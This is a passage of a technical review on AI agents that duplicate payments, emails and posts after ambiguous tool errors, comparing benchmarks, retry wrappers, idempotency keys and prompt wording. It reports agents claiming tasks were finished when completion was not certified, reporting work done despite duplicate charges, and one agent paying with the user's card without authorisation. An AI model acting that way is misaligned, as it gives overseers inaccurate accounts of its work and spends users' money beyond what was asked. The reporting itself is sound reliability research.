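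Before the experiment, Li predicted that the two rates would be practically equal, meaning within 5 points of each other. Part of the interval lies beyond that limit, so the test didn't confirm the prediction. Agents may be equally careless with both kinds of action or somewhat more careless with the irreversible kind. The data suggest that they are unlikely to be much more careful with irreversible actions, so a developer shouldn't count on an agent to take more care just because an action can't be undone.

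### Other tests of the same mistake

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) used matched pairs before LIMBO did, with tests drawn from 81 templates for software engineering tasks. Both cases in a pair showed the model the same timeout, but the action had been executed in only one of them. According to Li, who borrowed the idea, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the action's status or had a stable idempotency key. Sun also tried giving the models advice in the prompt, but Li reports that only the query and the key made the difference.

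Sun's figure of half is far higher than LIMBO's 0.5%, but the two measure different things. Sun's is the share of retries made without checking, and in a set of matched pairs, a retry can cause a duplicate only if the first attempt had gone through despite the error. The models also differed, but the options available to the agents probably mattered more. An agent with no status query can't check, so it must either retry or leave the job unfinished, and some of Sun's blind retries may have been gambles by models that interpreted the timeout correctly. LIMBO's agents could nearly always look something up or ask the operator. Together, the two studies suggest that strong models can interpret a timeout correctly but need a way to act on it, such as a status query or an operator to ask.

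*UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faults, also reports severe duplicate side effects after lost acknowledgements. The test is fairly small, with twelve independent groups of tasks and one fault per run. One of its baselines retries up to three times with growing pauses, so some of the duplicates may come from a fixed retry rule rather than a model's reading of an error.

Other tests of agents have missed this problem. *When Tools Fail*, a benchmark of how agents replan after something goes wrong, lists timeouts together with "not found" and "too many requests" errors as explicit failures that "clearly block execution paths". That is reasonable for a search query, since an agent without results can't continue, but a payment that times out may still have gone through. Li's review of earlier work on tool failures found that none of it tracked whether a failed write had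 taken effect, so duplicates didn't lower an agent's score. A developer who chose a model by such scores could end up with one that retries too readily, and training a model on them might teach it to do the same.

### When the harness words the error

The model often reads text written by the harness instead of the service's own reply, and that text can be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions that such software makes, based mainly on building one harness and testing ten others by hand. In one case, a harness starts simple read operations before the model has finished its reply. If the harness then discards that reply, it may tell the model that an operation was "not run" when it had run. This is harmless for a read, but the same false message about a payment could lead the model to pay again, even though its reasoning from that message was sound.

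Joshi also describes a command that keeps running after the harness has dropped the reply that started it, under an identifier the model never received. If that command sends a message, the model has no sign that it was sent. A harness can reduce the risk by wording its error messages carefully. For example, "No reply after 30 seconds; the command may still be running" is only slightly longer than "command failed" and is accurate in more cases.

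Agents also make the opposite error, reading a report of success as proof that the job was done. A command-line program ends by returning a number, and 0 conventionally means success. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of commands that don't return as expected, uses the term "false return" for a call that returns 0 without having done what the agent asked. An agent that trusts the 0 will leave the job undone. The study separates what the process did, what the harness recorded and what the agent reported. An investigator looking into a suspected duplicate would need the same separation to tell whether the model misread an accurate message or received a false one.

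Documented cases of the second kind that ended in a duplicate purchase or message are hard to find. This may be partly because the log shows a failed call followed by a successful one, just as it would after a correct recovery.

### From simulated services to real ones

Because Li arranged the faults in LIMBO, its percentages don't show how often agents make duplicates in practice. That also depends on how often real services carry out an action and then return an error, which varies by service. If this happens once in every 1,000 writes, then at LIMBO's rates for misleading 500s, the weaker models would make about one duplicate in 2,100 writes and the frontier models about one in 12,500. A company that sends a million emails a month would notice duplicates at either rate, but someone whose agent sends ten a day could go years without one.

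Real errors are also more varied than simulated ones. LIMBO has to give the same reply whether or not the action ran, because its comparison depends on the replies being identical. A real payment service may include an explanation or a reference number, which could help a careful model find out what happened. It may also return "payment failed" when the payment went through, which could mislead a model that handles a bare 500 well. Li also reached all nine models through one gateway and left settings such as reasoning effort at their defaults. A model that reasons for longer might check more often whether the action ran, or it might only produce better justifications for a retry it would have made anyway.

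## Checking before repeating: what it prevents and what it cannot

An agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through can check before paying again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares two runs of a task in which an agent had to send $200 to each of the user's eight coworkers through Venmo, a payment app. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a 500 error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200 and went on to the other seven. In the other, it started again from Alex without checking. The second $200 emptied the Venmo balance, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's automatic scoring missed the mistake because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

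Checking first gives the right result whether or not the payment went through, as long as the list of payments is up to date and the first request isn't still on its way.

### Verify-before-retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put the check in a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools, so that it doesn't depend on the model remembering to look. The wrapper works as follows:

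1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the service confirms the action, the wrapper reports success. If the service clearly refuses, the wrapper reports failure.
3. If the outcome is unclear, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks whether the intended result exists.
4. If the result exists, the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more. If the result is missing, it sends the request again with the same key. If it can't tell, it waits longer and checks again.

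The check must cover the whole result. Checking that an invoice has a row in the table isn't enough, because a half-finished write can leave a row without an amount. A developer therefore has to write a separate check for each kind of action. If the checks are still inconclusive when the attempts run out, the wrapper reports failure even though the action may have succeeded. A model that receives this failure message could start the task again.

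The team tested the wrapper with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks: activating a customer and recording an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. At the highest level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent and a 25% chance of its result being slow to appear.

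| Task | Fault level | Runs with a duplicate, without wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, with wrapper | p-value | Task success, without and with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 | 92%, 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 | 84%, 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 | 64%, 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 | 100%, 100% |
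| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 | 96%, 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 | 96%, 100% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference in duplicates at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but two of the six values are slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. That matters little, since each cell had only 25 runs and duplicates fell in all six rows. A run can count as a "success" even if it contains a duplicate. With the wrapper, the agent succeeded in every customer run at the high fault level, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate.

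A bigger problem is that the prompt told the agent without the wrapper to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The study therefore can't show how much a wrapper adds to an agent that already checks. Li rebuilt the checking part of the wrapper for LIMBO and tried it on four newer models that were free to check for themselves. Exactly-once success hardly changed. It went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5.

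A smaller experiment by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues separated the effects of checking and retrying. The agent made duplicates in about 42% of runs when it retried without checking, 28% when it checked and then retried if necessary, and 20% when it checked but never retried. The gap between 28% and 20% may be noise, but each retry is another call that can go wrong, and a retry after a misleading check creates a duplicate.

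### A request that is still on its way

A read-back shows only what has already happened. If the original request is waiting in a queue, it can take effect after the agent has looked, found nothing and sent another. This is a late commit. Suppose it happens to the $120 charge from the first section, at a payment service that doesn't recognise repeats:

| Time after the timeout | What happens | Charges on record |
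|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sees a timeout while its request is still in the queue | None |
| 20 s | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds nothing | None |
| 25 s | The agent sends the charge again, and it goes through | One, $120 |
| 30 s | The agent emails the receipt and reports the task as done | One, $120 |
| 90 s | The original request takes effect | Two, $240 |

The agent did check, and the list at 20 seconds was accurate. A second check at 30 seconds would have been just as reassuring, because it would have shown exactly one charge. Finding the charge confirms that it went through, as long as the agent can tell it from last month's, but finding nothing shows only that the charge isn't visible yet.

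Li published a trace in which Claude Opus 5.5 made this mistake with a LinkedIn post. The post timed out, and the agent listed the company's recent posts, then published the announcement again. It listed the posts a second time, finished the remaining work and reported the task complete. The original post appeared 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it.

An agent that checks before resending can still miss a request that has already run, because the data it reads may be out of date. Many services copy new records to a search index or a second database, and a query may not show them for a few minutes. In LIMBO episodes where the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending, the agent made duplicates 13.4% of the time when the list lagged and 0.8% of the time when it was always current.

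An empty list after a timeout can mean three things: the request never ran, it will run later, or it ran but the result isn't visible yet. Liu and colleagues test all three. The table shows how many charges the customer ends up with when there should be only one.

| What the agent does after the timeout | Never ran | Ran, and the list shows it | Ran, but the list lags | Will run later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
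| Sends again at once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks, and sends again if the list is empty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends again with the original key, which the service honours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checking may almost always give the right answer at a service with a current list and no long queues. The cases in the columns aren't equally common, so the table doesn't mean that checking is wrong half the time.

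### Why better checking can't close the gap

Li proves that no check can remove the problem for a write that isn't idempotent and doesn't accept a key. The proof compares two cases after a timeout, one in which the original request never runs and one in which it runs after a delay δ.

Suppose the agent always finishes the job in the first world within a time T. It can only do so by sending the request again, so it must resend before T. In the second world, if the original request takes long enough, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty list up to the moment when it resends. It therefore resends here too, and the original then takes effect as well. Li states the result for any δ greater than T + λ, where λ is the time a completed action takes to become visible. If the agent always finishes within 10 minutes and the list lags by 2 minutes, a request that runs more than 12 minutes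 late is certain to cause a duplicate.

The proof leaves a few options. The agent can give up the guarantee of finishing, which leaves some work undone. The service can promise that no request takes effect more than a certain time after the timeout. An agent that waits for that time plus the reading delay can then conclude from an empty list that the request did not take effect. Few services publish such a limit, and none of LIMBO's tools do. The agent can also ask someone who can see the service's queue, since the proof assumes the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. Finally, the service can accept a key that makes sending twice harmless.

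### Late commits and redelivery in LIMBO

The frontier models made duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement, but in 56% of late-commit episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest late-commit rate at 25%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 68%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest at 72%. A model can make fewer duplicates without checking more carefully. In one of Li's traces, GPT-6 Astra faced the same late LinkedIn post as Claude Opus 5.5 and asked the operator, and the company ended up with one post.

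Some agents waited before resending, but not for the right length of time. All 123 that waited at least a minute made a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lists with a documented delay, and they counted that delay from the error. Take an email that goes out 90 seconds after the timeout, in a mailbox whose Sent folder lags by two minutes. It shows up after 210 seconds. An agent that waits the documented two minutes looks at 120 seconds and finds nothing. (Agents that resent within a minute made duplicates less often, in 69% of 297 episodes, but this doesn't mean that waiting does harm. The agents that waited were mostly handling writes that accept no key.)

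Verify-before-retry cannot prevent duplicates caused by redelivery, because the agent sees an ordinary success and does not retry. Frontier models made duplicates in 74% of these episodes, with rates for individual models ranging from 74% to 75%. An agent could list its charges after every success and refund any extra one, but the customer would still have been charged twice.

For late commits and redelivery, the tool contract accounted for 81% of the variation in duplicates that Li's factors could explain, and the choice of model accounted for 8%. Using a better model therefore does little to prevent duplicates from these two faults, although it works well against careless retries.

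### Fewer duplicates without a list

One of LIMBO's social media platforms has no way to list posts, so an agent can't check whether its post went out. Frontier models still made duplicates less often there (13% of episodes) than with writes they could check against a current list (28%) or a lagging one (31%). The figures cover lost acknowledgements, misleading 500s, late commits and half-finished batches.

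When the agents had no list to check, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes, and the operator knew what had happened. When a list existed, they read it in 96% of episodes if it was current and 89% if it lagged, and many then trusted an empty result. Li concludes that a list that can't show delayed actions is worse than no list.

That goes further than the evidence. The 13% comes from a single simulated platform, and it depends on an operator who is available and always right. Current lists also prevent nearly all the duplicates that a lost acknowledgement would otherwise cause. Service providers would do better to keep the list and add what is missing, such as a "pending" entry for each queued request. A provider that can't do this could at least document how long a request may stay in the queue.

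### Waiting longer

When the original request might arrive late, an agent can wait before checking whether it went through. Li tested this by building the wait into the harness. When the model tried to repeat a write whose outcome was unknown, the harness held the repeat until a set time after the original request, plus any documented reading delay. It then checked for the original write and allowed the repeat only if the original was missing.

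The test used two kinds of late request. In one, every late request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, and half were under about 6 minutes. Times in the table are simulated minutes per episode.

| Rule | Exactly-once success, 90 s delay | Time | Exactly-once success, long-tailed delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
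| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Wait exactly as long as necessary | 100% | 2.3 | 99% | 19.5 |
| No waiting, but every write accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

With a fixed delay, waiting works extremely well once the wait is long enough. Waiting two minutes per uncertain write worked better than keys, because agents don't always use keys properly. With the long-tailed delay, waiting an hour still left 16% of episodes with a duplicate. In 18% of the simulated worlds, the original write took more than an hour, so any agent that sent the write again after checking created a duplicate.

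The 84% isn't a forecast, because the delays in real services are unknown and Li chose the distribution. A service whose requests always finish within a minute would produce results closer to those in the left-hand columns. The row for waiting exactly as long as necessary comes from a program that could see the requests still in transit. Its waits are much shorter than a fixed hour because most late requests arrive well before then. A service that showed its pending requests would give ordinary agents much of the same advantage.

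### Advice, reflection and a guard

Li's rules about errors mainly helped the weakest model, and asking the models to reflect helped none of them. Neither gives the agent any information about a request in transit.

Li also tested a guard, under 200 lines of code that sit between the model and the tools. It adds a key wherever the service accepts one and checks before allowing a repeat. If the list lags, the guard checks again after the documented delay. It blocks a repeat that nobody can verify and prompts the model to consult the operator. It also reports unknown outcomes to the model. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for four models combined. Its last two columns come from a version of LIMBO in which every non-idempotent write accepts a key.

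| Fault | Ordinary services | With guard | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading 500 | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard eliminated the duplicates that a check can prevent. It raised exactly-once success for the weakest model, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, from 59% to 76%, about where the strong models already were. It had no effect on duplicates caused by redelivery, and late-commit duplicates increased.

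Most of that increase came from GPT-6 Sol, whose late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. With the guard, the model asked the operator in 3% of these episodes, down from 12% without it, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's messages included a promise to verify before any identical retry, and Li thinks this made the model less cautious. The guard could see no more about pending requests than the model could, so its verification added little protection.

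Li's explanation fits the change in behaviour, but nobody has shown that the wording caused it in this model. Li tested removing the guard's messages only on the two models that the guard had helped most, and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%. Even so, a message such as "the outcome is unknown, and an empty list does not prove that nothing happened" would be safer than a promise to check.

Software on the agent's side can't prevent every duplicate. Li gave one version of the harness complete information about requests in transit, which no real harness has, and exactly-once success reached 87%. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services that didn't accept a key.

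### A key on every write

Only 2 of LIMBO's 11 kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key in the ordinary set-up. When Li made all 11 accept one and said so in the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. Adding the guard brought exactly-once success to 99%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

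This is the largest improvement in the study, but an agent's developer can't make it alone. Each provider has to change its own service and handle the key correctly. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that checks for a used key only when a request arrives. The original request passes the check and waits. The retry arrives with the same key and runs, because no action has been completed under that key yet. The original then runs too, because the service doesn't check again. The provider can prevent this by reserving the key as soon as the first request arrives.

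At such a service, checking and keys can protect each other. If a status query correctly shows that the original is pending, a rule that forbids retrying until the query returns "absent" prevents the duplicate. If the query wrongly returns "absent", Retinraj shows that the duplicate gets through even with the original key. Agents also don't always act on a query's result. In 6 of 1,296 episodes in which the original was pending at first, GPT-6 Luna read that the request was still in progress but tried to send it again. The simulated service reserved keys properly, so these attempts did no harm.

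A check is useful even when the key prevents a repeat, because the agent may still need to know what happened, for example if it has to send a receipt. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested set-ups with and without a check after lost and delayed replies. Simple set-ups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A set-up with keys and a record of actions, but no check afterwards, never repeated the action, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 of its trials on Linux. Adding the check established the outcome in all 100. The full system, which also kept tamper-proof evidence of each action, ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, though the study doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from the check.

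### Work left undone

In LIMBO's late-commit episodes, the original request always went through eventually, so agents that didn't resend it were exactly right 99% of the time. But if a request never ran, not resending it leaves a customer without an invoice.

Retinraj found this failure on a large scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to complete an invoice, a support ticket or a payment after the first attempt returned an error that left the outcome unclear. In 576 episodes, the first attempt never took effect, and the agents completed the job in only 39 of them. They made no duplicates, so a test that counted only duplicates would have given them a perfect score.

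The cause seems to have been the wording of the task, which asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge. The agents apparently took this as a limit on attempts. In a follow-up with the original wording, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged one tool call after the error, although checking and then resending takes two. Retinraj tested two additions to the instructions separately:

| Instructions | Jobs completed when the first attempt had not run |
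|---|---|
| Original wording | 10 of 288 |
| Plus a sentence saying that "exactly one" refers to the final effect, not the number of attempts | 276 of 288 |
| Plus a procedure: check, retry with the same key if absent, stop if done | 288 of 288 |
| Plus both | 288 of 288 |

Half of the error messages in this experiment also contained hostile instructions, but these can't explain the result. With harmless messages and the original wording, the two models still completed only 9 of 144 jobs.

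In LIMBO, by contrast, an instruction that each action should happen exactly once reduced duplicates with no clear loss of completed work. The two experiments used different models, tasks and wording, and in Retinraj's the first call was already in the conversation when the model took over, any of which could have affected the results. A developer can avoid the risk by describing the intended result, for example: "The customer should end up with exactly one invoice, even if that takes more than one attempt."

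### Choosing between checking, waiting and asking

A careful agent has to choose among these remedies each time an outcome is uncertain. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a controller that makes this choice systematically. It keeps a list of every situation that fits what the agent has seen. It allows an action only if it would add no violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those situations, and it declares a task finished only if the task is finished in all of them. After the timeout in the $120 example, the controller would forbid a second charge while the first might still go through. It would allow the retry if the service honours a key that hasn't expired.

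Once the controller was limited to safe actions, planning further ahead added almost nothing. The team tried four ways of choosing among those actions, from simple rules such as "check first, then wait" to a planner that looked several steps ahead. Each safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases and handed 6 to a person. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with one set of simple rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

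Small language models did much worse when they had to choose the next step themselves. With the same safety check blocking dangerous actions, two of them completed 9 of 58 cases when they saw only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when the planner also suggested the next step. Without the suggestions, they proposed 317 actions that the check rejected as unsafe and claimed 218 times that a task was finished when its completion couldn't be certified. Zhu and colleagues tested only small models, run on their own hardware, so a frontier model might need less help.

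The main obstacle to using this approach is that the controller needs advance information about how each service can behave, including possible delays and the results of future attempts. The simulation supplied that information, but a real payment company usually doesn't. If the information omits a possible delay, the controller can approve a retry that turns out to be a duplicate.

### What asking costs

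When neither a check nor a key can settle the question, the agent can ask a person. In LIMBO, the answer takes 15 simulated minutes, which is long for a customer at a checkout but probably acceptable for a monthly invoice. In the comparison of remedies, agents with no guard or added advice used an average of 0.6 simulated minutes of the operator's time per task, compared with 0.4 for agents with the guard.

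People spend more time answering an agent's questions as it makes more payments. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 0.1% of them time out, it will be unsure whether ten of them went through. At five minutes each, asking someone about all ten would take 50 minutes a day. Checking the list of payments first can reduce this time, because the agent doesn't need to ask about a payment that already appears there. It has to ask only when the payment isn't listed and the service doesn't accept a key.

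An agent also needs a rule for when nobody answers. When Li tested agents with an operator who never replied, the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator replied, so agents didn't generally respond to silence by resending. The safe course is to leave the action alone and report it as uncertain, so someone can deal with it later.

LIMBO's operator always knows the truth, which makes asking look more reliable than it may be in practice. A real employee may open the same list of charges the agent has just read. To learn more than the agent did, the employee needs access to the service's queue, a contact at the payment company, or enough time for a late charge to appear.

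## When the repeat does not look like the original

A conventional program that retries a payment usually resends its saved request, with the same amount, wording and key. A model instead rereads the conversation, which now ends with an error, and writes a new call. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), an engineering essay, lists ways the new call can differ: a reworded argument, fields in a different order, a number rounded differently, or a field that the first call lacked. Suppressing repeats therefore requires a rule for when two calls are the same action.

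### One receipt in two wordings

Suppose an agent has to email Dana a receipt for a $120 payment. The first email goes out, but the agent sees a timeout and writes the email again without checking whether the first was sent.

| Argument | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | dana@example.com | dana@example.com |
| Subject | Receipt for invoice 1047 | Receipt for invoice 1047 |
| Text | We have received your payment of $120. Thank you for your business. | We have received your payment of $120. Please keep this email for your records. |

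Suppose also that the harness creates an idempotency key for each call by hashing its arguments. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single character normally gives a different one, so the repeat gets a different key. The email service finds no earlier email under that key and sends the message, so Dana gets two receipts for one payment.

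The wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built makes each key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the call and the current time period. The wrapper's own retries are safe because they all carry the same key. But if the wrapper stops retrying an email and the model then rewords it, the content changes and so does the key. Even an unchanged email gets a new key if the model resends it in the next time period. With hour-long periods, for example, a call at 9:59 wouldn't match a repeat at 10:01.

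Some repeats differ from the original only in format. In *Stopping the LLM from calling the same tool twice*, Shahin imagines an agent that writes an invoice amount as 184000 and then as 184000.0, or a phone number with and without its country code. In a real but harmless case from one of Li's published traces, Claude Opus 5.5 listed the same LinkedIn posts twice and swapped the order of the two arguments. A harness can handle such cases by converting every call to a standard form before hashing it. That wouldn't help with Dana's receipt, because the two emails contain different sentences.

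A more tolerant rule compares only the fields that identify the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which each tool comes with a list of these fields. If their values match those of a call made in the previous 24 hours, the tool returns the earlier result and does nothing else. If the identifying fields were the recipient and invoice number, Dana would get one receipt however the model phrased it. But an ordinary email tool has no invoice number field, so somebody would have to add one.

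It is unclear how often models reword a retry. LIMBO suggests that it may be rare in tightly specified tasks. Li's waiting rule, described in the previous section, acted only on repeats that it recognised as identical to an earlier write. With a two-minute wait and a fixed delay, it reached 99% exactly-once success, so it must have recognised nearly all the repeats. But LIMBO's tasks describe their targets precisely, and a model that composes its own message has more room to change the wording when it retries.

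### Two orders the user did want

Suppose an office manager asks an agent at 9 a.m. to order a box of coffee, then at 3 p.m. asks for "another one, same as before." The agent makes two identical calls, and both are correct. A duplicate filter with a 24-hour window would return the stored result of the first call in response to the second. The agent would see an order number and report that the coffee was on its way, and the manager would have no reason to doubt it until only one box arrived.

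The table compares four rules for making keys, assuming that the service still remembers the morning's keys in the afternoon.

| How the key is made | Reworded receipt after a timeout | Second coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of all the arguments | Goes out twice | Lost |
| Hash of the identifying fields | Goes out once | Lost |
| Hash of all the arguments and the time period | Goes out twice | Lost if it falls in the same period |
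| One key for each intended action, reused for retries | Goes out once | Placed |

Comparing the arguments more carefully can't solve the problem with the coffee order, because the difference is in what the user wanted, and the arguments don't contain that. The same is true of the two identical requests for a rented computer in the first section.

### Where the key should come from

In *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property*, Pan proposes that the harness should create the key and the model should have no control over it. The key would combine identifiers for the agent run, the step in the task, the tool, and the customer or order involved. The harness would save it before sending the call. Two attempts at "send Dana's receipt" belong to one step and share a key, while the two coffee orders are separate steps with separate keys.

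This works only if the harness can identify which step a call belongs to. When a model requests a second charge after a timeout, the harness has to determine whether the call repeats the old step or starts a new one, which is the original problem again. Pan advises reusing a key when the "structural context" matches, but leaves the developer to decide what counts as a match.

Shahin's company takes a stricter approach, in which the agent first commits to a list of steps and can then make only the calls on that list. The manager's second request would add a second order to the list, while a timeout would add nothing. This suits a task the agent can plan from start to finish, such as billing three customers. It would suit Mona less well, because new tasks keep coming up when an agent runs a café. Shahin says the design hasn't yet run at scale.

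A stable key can also cause trouble if the wording changes, because services such as Stripe reject a key that arrives with different parameters. *Simple internal idempotency by ID* explains that this check protects users who accidentally put one key on two separate requests. A reworded retry triggers the same check. If the agent sent Dana's second email under the original key, a service with this check would return an error. Dana would still have only one receipt, but the agent might treat the error as a failure and retry with a new key. The harness can avoid this by saving the first call in full and resending it, whatever the model writes the second time.

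When a step comes up again, Pan lets the harness return the stored result, tell the model that it has already done the step, or repeat the action if a person has authorised it. The right choice depends on the tool. A second charge should need a person's approval, but a user who asks for two reminders may want both.

Even a perfect method of matching calls would miss some duplicates. Shahin imagines an agent that charges a customer with one tool and then sends a receipt with another, but an old receipt template charges the card again. The two calls have only the customer and the money in common. To catch the second charge, the harness would need information about each tool's side effects.

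### Keys that models leave out or change

Offering a key on every write greatly reduced duplicates in LIMBO. Li also studied the remaining failures using late commits, where the original request was still on its way when the agent repeated it.

| What the agent did | Repeats | Share that produced a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the original key | 432 | 0% |
| Sent the first attempt without a key | 56 | 68% |
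| Made a new key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

The models reused the original key in 88% of these 490 repeats. Most of the problems came from first attempts sent without a key, before any error had prompted the agent to be careful. Adding a key to the retry is too late, because the service can't match it with an original that has none.

In one of the cases with a new key, the agent added "-retry1" to the old key. That label would help a person reading a log, but the service treats any change to a key as a new operation. Two cases are too few to show how often models use a new key when they retry.

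Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and overwrite whatever key the model supplies on a retry. That would prevent both kinds of error, as long as the harness recognises the retry.

IdempotencyBench, a test suite by Gopnal Swamy (2026), had already shown with scripted agents that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. According to Li, Gopnal Swamy also argues that acting exactly once depends on the software that executes the calls, not on the prompt. Scripted agents can show what a changed key does, but they can't test the claim about prompts because they don't read them. In LIMBO, the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once did reduce duplicates.

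### RetryBench and the wrong key

An agent may also see several keys at once, for instance if a log includes a key from another operation. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues tested whether models pick the right one. Their rule for an acceptable retry, outlined earlier, is in full:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here a is the proposed retry, including its key or lack of one. What the agent has seen is o, and c covers the quality of that evidence and the service's guarantees. W(o, c) is the set of all situations that fit both. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀w means "for every situation w". The rule therefore accepts a retry in two cases:

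- The service guarantees that a repeat with this key has no further effect. The key must belong to the same operation with the same content, and it must still be valid.
- In every situation that fits the evidence, the original request has ended and had no effect.

An empty list alone therefore doesn't meet the second condition. If no situation fits the evidence, something is wrong with the agent's information, and the rule doesn't permit a retry.

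Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions at the end of October 2026, 960 about keys and 768 about the order of the options. The tasks were to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a software release and post a review comment. In each, the original call had timed out and a lookup had found nothing.

In the study of request keys, the prompt included the original key and a note that the service merges requests with the same key, even while the first is still running. The model could retry without a key, retry with a key of its choice, wait, declare the task complete and stop, or leave the matter unresolved. Retrying with the original key was safe and would finish the job. Some prompts also included a decoy key that offered no protection. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions, with 40 in each row.

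| How the prompt described the decoy | Used the valid key | Used the decoy | Waited or left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Every row had the same contract and the same valid key. Luna seems to have taken the name "recovery key" as a reason to use that key, although the prompt stated that different keys don't protect each other. A retry with this decoy is as risky as a retry without a key.

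The pattern held when the team tried three more phrases of each kind. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the decoy was some sort of "recovery key", in 113 of 120 when it was a neutral string, and in 93 of 120 when the prompt described it as unrelated. Without a decoy, Luna used the valid key in 117 of 120.

The label "unrelated" prevented duplicates but often left the work undone, and small changes in wording affected the results. Luna used the valid key 39 times out of 40 with the wording "not suggested for use", but only 25 times with "not an endorsement". Swapping the keys' names also mattered. In the "unrelated" row of the table, Luna used the valid key in 7 of 20 decisions when it was named "key-A" and 15 of 20 when it was named "key-B". A developer could avoid these problems by not showing the model other operations' keys, or by having the harness handle all keys.

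GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions under every description, so the task was easy for them. A harder test might still reveal some sensitivity to wording.

The second study offered no key and listed four actions in all 24 possible orders. Terra chose to retry in about 80% of decisions when retrying was first on the list, compared with 97% to 99% when it came later. GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 56% to 58% of decisions when retrying was first and 78% to 85% otherwise. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, the build and the review comment, and its cause is unknown. Liu and colleagues don't claim that fewer retries were better here, because the model hadn't been told how far it could trust the lookup.

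These results come from four artificial tasks and phrases that the researchers chose. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on. The model names don't identify fixed versions, so a later run could give different results.

An agent's behavior in a single decision also doesn't reliably predict its behavior over a whole task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it made duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that holds back once can still send the request again a few steps later.

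### Five bookings in one turn

A model can also write the same call several times in one response, before it has seen any result. The best-documented case is in *Book_Appointment tool calls fired in a single LLM turn after streaming timeout*, a support thread from Retell AI, whose software runs voice agents. A caller confirmed one appointment at 9:45, and the model produced five identical booking calls in the same millisecond, each with its own call ID. Retell's software executed all of them. The agent then also booked 9:30 and 10:15.

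The customer counted four successful calls out of five, but Retell's staff listed five consecutive appointment numbers. The customer's total of seven appointments fits the staff's figure. By the staff's count, four of the seven were duplicates of the 9:45 appointment, and two were other appointments that nobody had asked for.

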